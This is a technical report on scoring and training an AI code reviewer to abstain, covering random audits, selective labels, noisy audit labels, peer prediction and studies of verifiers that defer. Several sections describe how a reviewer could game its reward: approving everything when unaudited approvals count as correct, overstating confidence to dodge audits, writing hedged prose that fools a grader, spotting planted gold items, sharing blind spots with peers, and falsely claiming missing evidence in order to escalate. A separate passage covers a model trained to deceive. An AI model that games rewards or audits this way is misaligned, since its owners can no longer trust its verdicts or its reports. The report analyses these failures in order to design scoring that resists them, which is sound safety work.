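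An owner who can read the reviewer's activations can fit a probe to them after training and test it on new verdicts. If the probe identifies wrong verdicts much better than the reported uncertainty does, the activations contain information that the reviewer's reports leave out. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) applies this test to mathematics after training meant to improve calibration. According to a comment posted with the paper, the activations gave a much more reliable signal. The probe should not be part of the reward, because training against it could make its output misleading too.

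For selected work, the owner should group approvals by number of attempts and audit each group, including some approvals of work by authors who have worked with the reviewer for a long time. A small audit can detect a large distortion. If the reviewer reports a 0.94 probability that each approved piece of work is acceptable, but only 82 of 100 randomly chosen approvals are, the shortfall is about five standard errors. Engineers can also add known faults to work that already has a high reported probability and resubmit it. If the probability hardly falls, the reviewer is responding to something other than the faults.

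## Scoring a reviewer when only some verdicts are checked

The owner can score a verdict only by knowing whether it was right, and in everyday reviewing the owner often doesn't know. The engineer who reads an escalated change finds out whether it is acceptable, and whoever wrote a rejected change may object. But few people look at an approved change again unless something breaks. The owner therefore learns most about the changes the reviewer abstained on and least about approvals, where errors do the most harm.

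Researchers call this problem selective labels. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized it for machine learning in 2017. Medical statisticians have long studied a closely related problem, verification bias, which arises when doctors give only selected patients the definitive test that confirms a diagnosis.

Suppose the reviewer approves 8,000 changes and escalates 2,000. Engineers check all the escalated changes and find that 60% are acceptable. They also audit 160 randomly chosen approvals and find that 95% are acceptable. If the owner pools these 2,160 labels, only 63% of changes appear to be acceptable. The best estimate for all 10,000 changes is 88%, which counts each audited approval 50 times because only one in 50 approvals was audited.

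### How partial audits distort the reward

Suppose a correct verdict scores 1, a wrong one scores −4, and abstaining scores 0, so the threshold for giving a verdict is 0.8. Engineers audit 2% of verdicts, and unaudited verdicts score 0. A verdict with probability p of being right then scores 0.02 × (5p − 4) on average. This is positive exactly when p is above 0.8, so the threshold is still correct, but the average score only ranges from −0.08 to 0.02.

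Any reward or charge for abstaining now has far too much influence, because the reviewer receives it every time.

| Score for abstaining | Threshold if all verdicts are checked | Result if 2% are checked |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 0.82 | Abstaining is always best |
| 0 | 0.80 | Threshold stays at 0.80 |
| −0.1 | 0.78 | Abstaining is never best |

If a fraction a of verdicts is checked, an abstention score of r has the same effect as a score of r/a under full checking. When 2% are checked, an abstention score of 0.1 has the same effect as a score of 5, which is more than any verdict can receive.

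Counting unaudited approvals as correct is worse. An approval then earns 0.98 + 0.02 × (5q − 4) = 0.90 + 0.1q on average, where q is the probability that the change is acceptable. Approving a change that is certainly faulty earns 0.90, while escalating it earns 0. If unaudited rejections still score 0, a rejection earns at most 0.02, so the reviewer does best by approving everything.

### Random audits with known probabilities

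The owner can remove the distortion by choosing audits at random and dividing each audited score by the probability of an audit. With a 2% chance of an audit, a correct audited verdict earns 1/0.02 = 50 points, a wrong one loses 200, and an unaudited one still scores 0. The average score is 0.02 × (50p − 200(1 − p)) = 5p − 4, the same as under full checking. An abstention score of 0.1 again raises the threshold only to 0.82.

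This method increases the variance of the scores. The table shows the spread for a reviewer that is right 95% of the time. Its average score is 0.75 in every row.

| Scoring | Unaudited | Audited and right | Audited and wrong | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every verdict checked | – | 1 | −4 | 1.1 |
| Divide by the audit probability | 0 | 50 | −200 | 9.3 |
| Assume right, then correct | 1 | 1 | −249 | 7.9 |
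| Assume the average, then correct | 0.75 | 13.25 | −236.75 | 7.7 |

The third row shows that an owner can count unaudited verdicts as correct if a discovered error loses 249 points instead of 4. Starting from a good guess of the score reduces the variance a little, but the variance is still about 50 times as large as under full checking. To measure the average score with a standard error of 0.1, the owner needs about 120 verdicts if all are checked and about 8,700 under simple division. Only about 174 of those 8,700 need an audit, so the main drawback is the wait for enough verdicts.

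In training, the owner can often avoid the large scores. The owner can randomly select 2% of changes before the reviewer sees them, audit those changes, and train only on them with the ordinary scores. One audit shows whether the change is acceptable, so the owner can use it to score all eight reviews in a GRPO group. The owner needs to divide the score by the chance of a check when that chance depends on what the reviewer does.

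An owner may want to audit doubtful approvals more often, for example 10% of those with a confidence below 0.95 and 1% of the rest. If a wrong approval loses 4 points when audited, the average loss is 0.4 points at a confidence of 0.94 but only 0.04 at 0.96, so the reviewer could escape most of the penalty by overstating its confidence. Dividing the penalty by the audit rate, 0.1 or 0.01, makes the average loss 4 points in both cases.

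The audits must be random, and every kind of verdict must have some chance of being audited. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives similar conditions for estimating performance exactly. Among items that look alike in the records, whether an item gets a label must not depend on the true answer, and no kind of item may have a zero or near-zero chance of being labelled. Otherwise the data may only narrow performance to a range, which can be wide. If engineers pick 160 of 8,000 approvals on a hunch and find 8 errors, the error rate across all 8,000 could in principle be anywhere from 0.1% to 98.1%.

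Hunches also cause trouble because they depend on information that nobody records. An engineer might reread a change because its author seemed tired that day. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that a model trained on the resulting labels has a selection bias, which the usual adjustments cannot remove because they need the unrecorded information. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, note that standard corrections often fail even when all the relevant information is recorded. If engineers never reread approved changes to documentation, for example, no weighting can replace the missing labels. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling some gaps using cases on which experts decide consistently.

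Random escalation can serve the same purpose as an audit. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that sees the true answer only when it abstains. The learner starts with a list of candidate rules, each of which gives a verdict or abstains on every item, and drops any rule whose verdict turns out to be wrong. When the remaining rules agree, it follows them. When they disagree, it abstains with probability p to learn the answer, and otherwise gives one of their verdicts.

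Over T items, this exploration adds at most about pT abstentions, compared with the rule that makes no mistakes and abstains least. The limit on mistakes is proportional to 1/p, so halving p halves the extra abstentions and doubles the limit. Gangrade and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a better trade-off as T grows, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. An owner could also concentrate checks where plausible versions of the reviewer disagree, but the guarantee is about avoiding nearly all mistakes and doesn't weigh them against the cost of escalation.

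### Double or Nothing

Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, faced the same problem with people. Companies pay crowd workers small sums online to label pictures or transcribe text, and they can check only a few of the answers. Shah and Zhou hide G gold-standard questions, whose answers the company already knows, at random positions in the task. The worker's bonus depends only on those questions:

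- a correct answer multiplies the bonus by 1/T
- a skipped question multiplies it by 1
- a wrong answer multiplies it by 0

The bonus starts at T^G times the maximum, where T is the threshold and G is the number of gold questions, so a worker who answers every gold question correctly gets the maximum. With T = 0.5, three gold questions and a maximum of 80 cents, the bonus starts at 10 cents, doubles with each correct answer and falls to zero after any mistake.

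A worker who wants the highest expected bonus answers a question only when their confidence p is above T. Let m be the bonus without a particular gold question. Skipping that question leaves m unchanged. Answering it gives m/T with probability p and nothing otherwise, an average of m × p/T, which is more than m exactly when p is above T. At T = 0.8, answering with 90% confidence raises the expected bonus by 12.5%, and answering with 70% confidence lowers it by 12.5%. The worker does not know which questions are gold, but the comparison is the same for every possible selection, so the same rule applies to every question. The argument assumes that the worker's beliefs about different questions are independent.

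Adding scores instead of multiplying them gives the same threshold. If the maximum is 1, a correct answer can earn 1/G, a skip T/G and a wrong answer nothing, which is a ternary reward on another scale. The multiplicative rule is used because it pays less to people who do no work. In the example with a maximum of 80 cents, a worker who skips every question, or guesses on questions with two options, averages 40 cents under the additive rule and 10 cents under the multiplicative one.

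Shah and Zhou prove that their rule is the only one that both gives workers the right incentive and satisfies a condition they call "no free lunch". The condition is that a worker who attempts one or more gold questions and gets them all wrong receives the minimum payment.

The proof starts from an equation that any rule with threshold T must satisfy. For each gold question, with the results on the others held fixed,

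T × (pay if right) + (1 − T) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped.

If the minimum payment is zero, a worker with one wrong answer who skips the rest must receive nothing. If the worker answers a second question instead of skipping it, the right-hand side of the equation is zero. Payments cannot be negative, so the worker must receive nothing whether the second answer is right or wrong. Repeating this step shows that a single wrong answer always reduces the payment to zero. The equation then implies that a right answer pays 1/T times as much as skipping, which is the multiplicative rule.

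No scoring rule can encourage honest abstention and also meet the slightly stricter condition that a worker who skips everything also receives the minimum, because someone whose confidence is below T on every question would then gain by guessing on at least one.

The experiments covered nine tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, including recognizing the Golden Gate Bridge and transcribing licence plates. In each task, 35 workers received a fixed amount per correct gold answer, 35 worked under the multiplicative rule with an option to skip, and 35 under a version with several confidence levels. Error rates among attempted answers were much lower under both new rules than under the fixed payment, and total spending was similar or lower. When Shah and Zhou combined the answers of 3 to 11 workers by majority vote in the five multiple-choice tasks, the skip rule usually produced fewer errors than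 the fixed payment, often half as many or fewer.

These results show that people skip sensibly when they have the option and a reason to use it, but not that the multiplicative rule caused the improvement, because workers on the fixed payment could not skip. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary and would not expect moderate changes in the payments to affect the results much, since workers had little time with each rule and little money at stake. The thresholds ranged from 0.33 to 0.67, well below the 0.9 that the code reviewer needs for approvals.

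### From paid workers to trained models

A crowd worker can work out when to skip by reading the payment rule, but a model trained by policy gradients has to learn this from rewards. The same threshold T applies to both, because the training objective is to maximize average reward, which under the multiplicative rule is highest when the model answers only if its confidence is above T.

However, the reason for multiplying mostly does not apply to AI reviewers. Crowdsourcing platforms do not let companies fine workers, and any money paid to a guesser is wasted. A model's reward can be negative and costs its owner nothing, so an additive score with a penalty works as well.

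Multiplying also makes learning harder. Suppose each reward covers ten gold changes, and the reviewer judges all ten with a 60% chance of being right on each. It gets all ten right only 0.6% of the time, so 99.4% of its rewards are zero. A zero reward also doesn't identify which verdict was wrong.

The multiplicative rule may also make collapse more likely. Take the earlier mix of four doubtful changes (each with a 60% chance of a correct verdict) and one clear one (98%), at a threshold of 0.9. Suppose the reviewer starts by judging all five. Under an additive reward, the push against judging each doubtful change is 3.75 times as strong as the push towards judging the clear one. Under the multiplicative rule it is 6.1 times as strong, because the doubtful verdicts reduce the bonus that the clear verdict would multiply.

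The hidden check is the most useful part of the scheme for a trained reviewer, but a model can learn to recognize gold items in ways that a worker on a short task cannot. It may memorize them if training repeats them. If engineers make gold items by planting faults in good code, the model may learn what planted faults look like and be careful only when it sees one. Random audits of real changes avoid both problems as long as the owner keeps choosing new changes to audit.

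### Wrong audit labels

Auditors also make mistakes. Suppose an audit gives the wrong result with probability e, whether the verdict was right or wrong. A verdict with probability p of being right then passes the audit with probability p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + p(1 − 2e). The reviewer earns more by giving the verdict when this exceeds t, which means

p > (t − e)/(1 − 2e).

| Intended threshold | e = 0.02 | e = 0.05 | e = 0.10 |
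|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 0.96 | 0.98 | never | never |

At t = 0.96 and e = 0.05, the formula gives 1.01, so no verdict is worth giving. Even a reviewer that is certain and right passes only 95% of its audits, below the 96% needed to offset the penalty of 24.

If the owner knows e, they can correct for it by lowering the threshold used in training to e + t(1 − 2e). Here that is 0.05 + 0.96 × 0.9 = 0.914, which corresponds to a penalty of 10.6 instead of 24. The reviewer then answers when the true probability is above 0.96. The result is sensitive to the estimate of e. If the real error rate is 3%, the effective threshold is 0.94, and if it is 7%, the threshold is 0.98.

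*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) develops this kind of correction for proper scores. Let e₀ be the chance that a wrong verdict passes and e₁ the chance that a right verdict fails, and let S(right) and S(wrong) be the scores the owner would give if the truth were known. The corrected scores are:

- after a pass, [(1 − e₀) × S(right) − e₁ × S(wrong)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)
- after a fail, [(1 − e₁) × S(wrong) − e₀ × S(right)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

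On average, these scores equal those the reviewer would have received from perfect audits. In the example, a pass earns 2.4 and a fail loses 25.4, the same ratio of 10.6. The formula doesn't work when e₀ + e₁ = 1, because a verdict is then equally likely to pass whether it is right or wrong.

To estimate e, the owner can have two engineers audit the same changes independently. If each is wrong 5% of the time, they disagree on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the changes. Errors that both engineers make don't show up as disagreements, and these may be common if some faults are hard for any engineer to see.

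Auditors raise the effective threshold for approval when they wrongly fault good changes and lower it when they miss faults. For example, if they miss a third of the faulty changes, a threshold of 0.9 falls to 0.85.

A grader that credits hedged text gives the reviewer another way to avoid the threshold. Suppose the reviewer writes that a change "looks broadly fine, although some cases may need attention", and a language model grades this as correct 90% of the time whether or not the change is acceptable. With a penalty of 4, the hedge earns an average of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 points per change. This is more than the reviewer would earn by abstaining, or by giving a plain verdict when p is below 0.9. Training would therefore replace honest abstentions and moderately confident verdicts with vague prose. The owner can prevent this by scoring only a fixed verdict field and treating any reply without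 a clear verdict as wrong.

### Scoring by agreement with other reviewers

An audit cannot settle some questions, such as whether a report is well argued. For these, the owner can score each reviewer against other reviewers. Carvalho and Larson (2013) do this for scientific journals in *On a Reliable Peer-Review Process*. They turn each review into a forecast of what the other reviewers will report, then grade the forecast with a proper scoring rule. They prove that honest reviews earn the highest expected score if reviewers cannot influence each other and know nothing useful about a manuscript before reading it.

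The second condition rarely holds for code. Suppose everyone knows that 90% of changes are acceptable, and each reviewer independently judges 80% of changes correctly. A reviewer that finds a fault should still estimate a 69% chance that the change is acceptable and a 62% chance that another reviewer will approve it, so it will agree with its peer more often if it doesn't report the fault.

Other methods, known as peer prediction, are designed to handle such common knowledge. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies one to language models. A small model, called the expert, predicts one participant's answer before and after seeing a second participant's answer. The second participant earns the increase in the log probability that the expert assigns to the first participant's answer, so raising that probability from 0.5 to 0.8 earns ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47.

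In their main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first damaged Llama 3.1 8B by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. Training it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores then restored most of its lost accuracy. The expert had only 135 million parameters, yet its scores worked better than the direct judgments of a model with 7 billion. Four copies of the same Llama model produced the answers, and only one was told to deceive. The experiment therefore shows that the method can penalize a lone deceiver among honest models, but not that it can detect mistakes that all the copies make.

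Shared mistakes are the main weakness of scoring by agreement. Suppose two reviewers approve every change of a certain kind, and 40% of those changes contain a fault that neither can see. The two always agree, so a reviewer trained on agreement would learn to report a confidence of 1 in verdicts that are right 60% of the time. Reviewers built from the same model, or trained on similar data, are especially likely to share such blind spots.

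Treating a peer's verdict as a noisy label does not solve this. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes a method that builds a stand-in for the truth from peers' predictions, estimates its error rates across many events, and corrects the scores accordingly. *Replication Markets* (2020) applies the method to forecasts about scientific claims and notes that, under some assumptions, the error-rate estimates become exact as the number of predictions grows. But the correction works only if the stand-in's errors are unrelated to the reviewer's. In the example above, more predictions would only confirm that the two reviewers agree.

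Scoring reviewers by agreement can also reward them for ignoring the work. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, give the example of students grading each other's essays, who can all easily see length and formatting. If every student grades by length, they agree perfectly without reading anything. Gao and colleagues prove that no scoring method can guarantee that honest grading earns the highest reward if it uses only the students' reports and is designed without knowledge of how their observations are related. Qiu and colleagues' guarantee avoids this result by assuming that each participant has a single private answer to report. It covers only deception by one participant at a time, and they leave collusion largely as an open problem.

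Gao and colleagues then ask whether peer scores at least reduce the number of audits needed. They compare two schemes that audit some reports at random. One gives a constant reward for unaudited reports, and the other rewards agreement with peers. For all the peer methods they examined, under fairly mild conditions, the constant reward needs no more audits to make honest effort worthwhile. This is because a student who switches from grading by length to reading loses the reward for agreeing with the others, so audits have to make up for that loss as well as for the effort of reading.

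If unaudited verdicts earn a constant reward, the required audit rate is the points a reviewer loses by working carefully divided by the points it expects to gain in an audit. For example, if reading a change carefully lowers a reviewer's reward by 0.01 points, perhaps through a penalty for long reasoning, and raises its expected audit score by 0.5, auditing 2% of verdicts is enough. To compare peer methods with audits, *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) rates each method by the share of tasks an owner would have to check against the truth to get equally good results. The scale runs from 0 for random rewards to 1 for checking every task.

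Peers can still help decide which verdicts to audit. Gao and colleagues suggest, as future work, letting the chance of a check depend on the reports. The owner of the code reviewer might audit 20% of approvals when a second reviewer disagrees and 1% when it agrees, dividing each audited score by its audit probability (0.2 or 0.01). Audits of agreed approvals will find few errors, but only they can reveal faults that both reviewers miss.

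## Whether results from question answering hold for reviewing

Most experiments that train models to abstain use factual questions, mathematics problems or puzzles, which have one short answer that a program can compare with a reference. A code reviewer chooses between only two verdicts, reads far more text, and often has to judge a change without all the evidence. Some of the studies below let AI reviewers abstain, but none rewarded them for abstaining. Only one model below learned abstention from a reward, and it answers questions instead of reviewing.

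### How reviewing differs

A guess at an open-ended question is usually wrong, so a model that abstains when it has no idea almost always avoids an error. Blind guesses are right much more often in reviewing. If 80% of changes are acceptable, a reviewer that approves without reading is right 80% of the time. That passes a threshold of 0.5 or 0.75, but not the 0.9 that the code reviewer's owner requires for approvals. Rejections need only 0.5, so the reviewer needs two thresholds, and experiments with a single penalty do not show whether training can produce both.

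The length of the material under review also matters. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) studied models that check an AI agent's planned actions, such as refunds and order changes in an online shop, before they run. Each test pairs a sound plan with a copy whose last action is wrong. The model sees one to eight actions but no results from them, because none has run yet.

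In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B to detect the errors, without an option to abstain. The table shows its results on shopping tasks it had not trained on. AUROC here measures how well its error probabilities separate faulty plans from sound ones.

| Plans used in training | Plans tested | Faulty plans caught | Sound plans rejected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 actions | 1 action | 97.5% | 35.5% | 0.97 |
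| 1–2 actions | 8 actions | 97.5% | 93.5% | 0.67 |
| All lengths | 1 action | 98.0% | 29.0% | 0.97 |
| All lengths | 8 actions | 91.5% | 29.0% | 0.92 |

The model trained on short plans ranked long ones poorly, so moving the cut-off would not have fixed the problem. The missing results caused part of the loss. When the researchers supplied them, the drop in AUROC between two and eight actions shrank from 0.24 to 0.11. There were only 31 sound plans at each length, but the difference is large enough that an owner should not assume a reviewer trained on short changes can judge long ones.

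Many defects in real work are omissions, which are hard to see because no line of the work is wrong. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, collected 154 attempts by a GPT-5.4 coding agent to fix issues in open-source Python projects. Of these, 101 failed hidden tests, and 76 of those failures were omissions. One task was to make a function accept only true or false. The agent's patch checked whether the value was in the list (True, False), but Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the function still accepted 1.

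Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, accepted all nine omissions in one set when it saw only the patch. In another test, the researchers deleted one branch of logic from each of 15 correct patches. Working from organized notes on the patch, Llama caught 7% of these omissions and GPT-4.1 caught 53%. Both caught all of them once the missing piece was named in the notes, so the difficulty was in noticing the omission rather than judging it. This is a problem for any abstention method, because a reviewer that has not noticed a gap has little reason to report doubt.

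A reviewer may also abstain either because the judgement is hard, such as whether a design is worth its complexity, or because it lacks evidence, such as a test result or a file in another repository. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that no reviewer inspects all of a large codebase, so the evidence a reviewer needs is absent unless the surrounding system records it. More reasoning may help with a hard judgement, but it cannot supply a missing test result.

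In Guo and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1's abstentions were mostly of the second kind. It abstained on 40 of 61 correct patches when given organized but unchecked notes, but accepted all 61 when given the official test results. Those tests also define which patches count as correct, so this result is an upper limit on what better evidence can do.

### Verifiers that can accept, reject or defer

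In Han and colleagues' main experiments, the models had to accept or reject every plan. On longer plans, Llama 3.3 70B rejected almost everything, including 94% of sound plans with eight actions. The model might have rejected some plans because it could not tell whether they were sound, so the researchers ran a further test with a third option, "defer", for cases where the available observations are not evidence for or against the last action. They offered this option in the prompt and did not train the model to use it.

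The table shows the results on the shopping tasks. The last column is the share of faulty plans caught minus the share of sound plans rejected, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Actions | Sound plans deferred | Faulty plans deferred | Decided sound plans rejected | Decided faulty plans caught | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 16% | 74% | 0.58 |
| 2 | 7% | 20% | 10% | 73% | 0.62 |
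| 3 | 32% | 33% | 19% | 80% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 45% | 42% | 47% | 78% | 0.31 |
| 8 | 61% | 38% | 75% | 93% | 0.18 |

On plans with eight actions, the model deferred 95 times and cited a missing observation in 93 of those cases. That was a sensible reason to defer, but the verdicts it did give were poor. It gave verdicts on only 12 sound plans and rejected 9 of them. If one plan in ten were faulty, about 18% of its rejections at this length would be correct, far below the 50% that the code reviewer's owner requires.

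The model's verdicts changed when it was given the option to defer, even where it did not use that option. On one-action plans, it deferred on none of the sound ones and rejected 16% of them, compared with 42% under the original prompt. Han and colleagues therefore compare plan lengths only within the new test.

On AppWorld, a set of tasks that involve operating several apps, the model deferred at most 29% of sound plans, and the difference in the last column was about the same at one action (0.50) as at eight (0.49). Many actions there return nothing, so the model was missing less evidence. Abstention rates measured on one kind of work may therefore be a poor guide to rates on another.

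### A staged reviewer of coding patches

Guo and colleagues also built a reviewer that does not rely on the official tests. It works in stages and stops as soon as one of them gives a verdict:

1. A program rejects a submission that changes no code.
2. A program rejects a patch that introduces an error detectable without running the code.
3. A language model writes a test for the issue. The test counts only if it fails on the original code. The patch is accepted if it passes the test and rejected if it fails.
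4. Llama 3.1 8B reviews the remaining patches five times, choosing "accept", "reject" or "uncertain". The majority decides, and a tie counts as uncertain.

The researchers fixed this procedure in advance and ran it once on 121 patches they had set aside. The first three stages decided 36 of them, and the model abstained on 13 of the other 85. It had the option to abstain but no training in when to use it. The published rates imply these counts:

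| Patches | Accepted | Rejected | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 acceptable | 4 | 21 | 7 |
| 89 defective | 15 | 68 | 6 |

Only 4 of the 19 approvals were right. With the owner's usual penalties of 10 for a wrong approval, 2 for a wrong rejection and 1 for an escalation, the total penalty is 150 + 42 + 13 = 205. Escalating all 121 patches would give a total of 121. Escalating the 19 approved patches and leaving the other decisions unchanged would give 74.

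The 13 abstentions were reasonable, since rejecting those patches would have incurred a penalty of 14, compared with 13 for escalating them. The larger problem was that the system automatically accepted patches that passed the generated test. Only 30% of those patches were correct, because one test rarely covers everything the issue requires. A failed test was better evidence, since 82% of those rejections were right. An owner could keep the automatic rejections and treat a passed test as one piece of evidence among others.

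Three-quarters of these patches were defective, so rejecting every patch would have wrongly rejected only 64 sound ones. On a team whose changes are mostly sound, the same rejection rates would produce many more wrong rejections. Guo and colleagues describe the system as a stress test rather than a reviewer ready for use.

### Withholding criticism in peer review

*ActReview* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to review scientific papers. Each prompt names one type of weakness, such as missing theoretical justification, and the model must describe it or answer "None" if the paper does not have it. "None" differs from escalation because it is a finding that the paper is sound on that point, and the model has no way to report that it cannot tell.

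Every training example contained a weakness that a real reviewer had raised, so the model never saw "None" as a correct answer. But reinforcement learning gave zero reward to criticisms that invented content or addressed the wrong weakness. The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 pairs of a paper and a weakness that a reviewer had raised, and on 360 pairs in which the paper did not appear to have the weakness.

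| Model | "None" when the weakness was absent | "None" when a reviewer had raised it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepReviewer-14B | 12.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 31.4% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.7% | 3.3% |
| ActReview, trained on examples | 71.4% | 3.8% |
| ActReview, after reinforcement learning | 78.3% | 4.6% |

Training on well-supported criticism seems to have taught the model to withhold unsupported criticism. But the comparison leaves out the untrained 8-billion-parameter model, so the size of the improvement is unknown. GPT-5.4 labeled which weaknesses were absent, and a person agreed with its labels on 27 of the 29 pairs checked.

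An error rate of 21.7% is still high when the model checks a paper for all 17 types of weakness. If a paper has three of them, the model would report about three real weaknesses and another three that the paper doesn't have. The true rate could be higher, because the researchers preferred absent weaknesses from categories that no reviewer had raised for the paper, which are probably easier to rule out.

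### Reviews with no option to abstain

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied reviews of the files that tell coding agents how to behave in a project. No test can establish whether such an instruction is necessary or up to date, so reviewing these files depends heavily on judgement and knowledge of the project. In real reviews, 39.5% of AI comments summarized the change without evaluating it. An owner might mistake such a comment for approval, but it is closer to an abstention that nobody escalates.

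The researchers also gave three AI review tools 446 past changes, with access to the full project, and counted how many of the 1,912 concerns that people had raised were also found by the tools. The best tool found 3.9% and the worst 1.3%. This measure ignores valid concerns that people did not raise, so it is not an error rate. Still, no tool found any of the 38 concerns about invented content.

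Some reviews were confidently wrong. A tool praised one file for its correct folder structure, although the file referred to a folder that did not exist. In another case, the author had decided to support only Python 3.12 and to ignore graphics processors for now, and a tool recommended the opposite on both points. A reviewer that did not know the author's intentions should have asked. Yang and colleagues offer these cases as illustrations, not as an estimate of how often such errors occur. They recommend that future reviewers fix simple defects themselves and ask a maintainer specific questions about the rest. Their experiment does not show whether the tools would have abstained in the right places if they had been able to.

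### Abstaining to save effort

A reviewer can often resolve its doubts by opening another file or running a test. If that work lowers its reward, the reviewer may abstain early instead. In the same experiments on instruction files, 141 of the 446 reviews by one tool, Codex, were shorter than 600 characters and dismissed the change in a sentence. The cause is unknown, but a training reward could produce the same behaviour.

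Suppose the code reviewer skims a change and estimates a 0.7 probability that it is acceptable. Reading the tests would have a 60% chance of raising this estimate to 0.98 and a 40% chance of lowering it to 0.28. A correct verdict earns 1, a wrong approval −9, a wrong rejection −1 and an abstention r.

After skimming, approving earns −2 on average and rejecting earns −0.4, so abstaining is best unless r is below −0.4. After reading, the reviewer can approve at 0.98 for an average of 0.8, or reject at 0.28 for an average of 0.44. If it always gives a verdict after reading, it earns an average of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.44 = 0.66. In the table, it can also abstain after reading when that earns more.

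| Reward for abstaining | Skim and abstain | Read, then choose | Gain from reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.20 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The reviewer will read the tests only if the gain exceeds the penalty for reading them. A designer who wants shorter reasoning might subtract 0.02 points for every thousand tokens. If reading the tests takes 20,000 tokens, the penalty is 0.4 points. The reviewer then reads them when abstaining earns 0, but stops after skimming when abstaining earns 0.3. If the computing costs the owner only 0.05 on the same scale, each escalation after skimming wastes about 0.61 points. The owner can avoid this by basing both the length penalty and the abstention reward on actual costs.

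These early abstentions are honest by the usual definition, because the reviewer's chance of being right is 0.7 and the threshold for approval is 0.9. Tests of calibration or thresholds will therefore not reveal them. To find them, the owner can take a random sample of escalated changes, make the reviewer read more, and count how many it can then decide correctly.

In Chen and colleagues' model of paying for information, the agent picks the level of effort that gives it the highest expected score minus the cost of that effort. In general, then, the designer needs a scoring rule under which no other level leaves the agent better off than the intended one. According to Chen and colleagues, Neyman and colleagues (2021) studied the case in which effort is the number of samples an agent draws, which resembles a reviewer deciding how many tests to run.

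Requiring the reviewer to report its confidence does not remove the problem. Under RLCR's reward, an honest reviewer's expected reward is the square of its chance of being right. This averages 0.49 after skimming and 0.6 × 0.98² + 0.4 × 0.72² = 0.78 after reading. Reading therefore adds 0.29, which is less than the length penalty of 0.4, so the reviewer skims and truthfully reports a confidence of 0.7, and a program escalates the change.

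Doubling the score raises the gain to 0.59, which is enough to make reading worthwhile, and keeps the rule proper. In Chen and colleagues' model, the designer pays the score in money, so a larger score costs more, whereas training points cost nothing. Their designer also has to learn the agent's costs by trying different rules and watching its choices. The owner of an AI reviewer can measure the reviewer's costs more directly, by fixing the amount of reading at several levels and comparing accuracy with tokens used.

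### Abstentions that name the missing evidence

Another way to discourage lazy abstentions is to require a reason that someone can check. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to abstain on questions that lack necessary information and to say what is missing. For example, one question asks for x² + y without defining y. The researchers first trained the model on written examples and then used GRPO with these rewards:

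| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the gap named correctly | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", otherwise | −1 | 0.3 |

A response in the required format earned another point. During training, a small language model checked whether the explanation matched a reference, and a stronger model did this for the results below. Those results come from the researchers' own test set of about 2,900 questions.

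| Model | Answerable: correct | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained | Unanswerable: gap named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Examples only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Full method without the reward for naming the gap | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| Full method | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, for comparison | 78.6% | 8.5% | 52.2% | 46.5% |

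The full method taught a small model to identify missing information more often than a much larger one, although the small model answered far fewer answerable questions correctly. The reward for naming the missing information helped only a little, raising the share of these abstentions with a correct explanation from 78% to 81%. The written examples mattered more. Without them, the model abstained on 65.1% of unanswerable questions but named the missing information on only 8.5%. The penalty for needless abstention was also important. When Liang and colleagues removed it, the model abstained on 36.2% of answerable questions.

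This reward covers missing evidence but not hard judgements. If the model knows that a question is answerable and has a 5% chance of solving it, guessing earns 0.05 on average and abstaining loses 1. A reviewer trained this way would guess on difficult changes, or falsely claim that a document is missing so that it could escalate. Abstaining on a hard judgement should therefore earn the ordinary abstention reward.

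In a useful escalation, a code reviewer might say that the verdict depends on whether the function handles an empty list, and that the test results for that case are missing. Designers could create training items by removing a file or test result that the correct verdict depends on, then compare the reviewer's explanation with what they removed. After deployment, the owner could supply the item the reviewer named and see whether the reviewer then reaches the right verdict.

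Han and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers can identify real gaps. In the accept-or-reject version of their shopping test, supplying the withheld results cut the share of sound plans rejected at eight actions from 94% to 29%. It also reduced the share of faulty plans caught from 97% to 78%, but the model became far better at telling sound plans from faulty ones.

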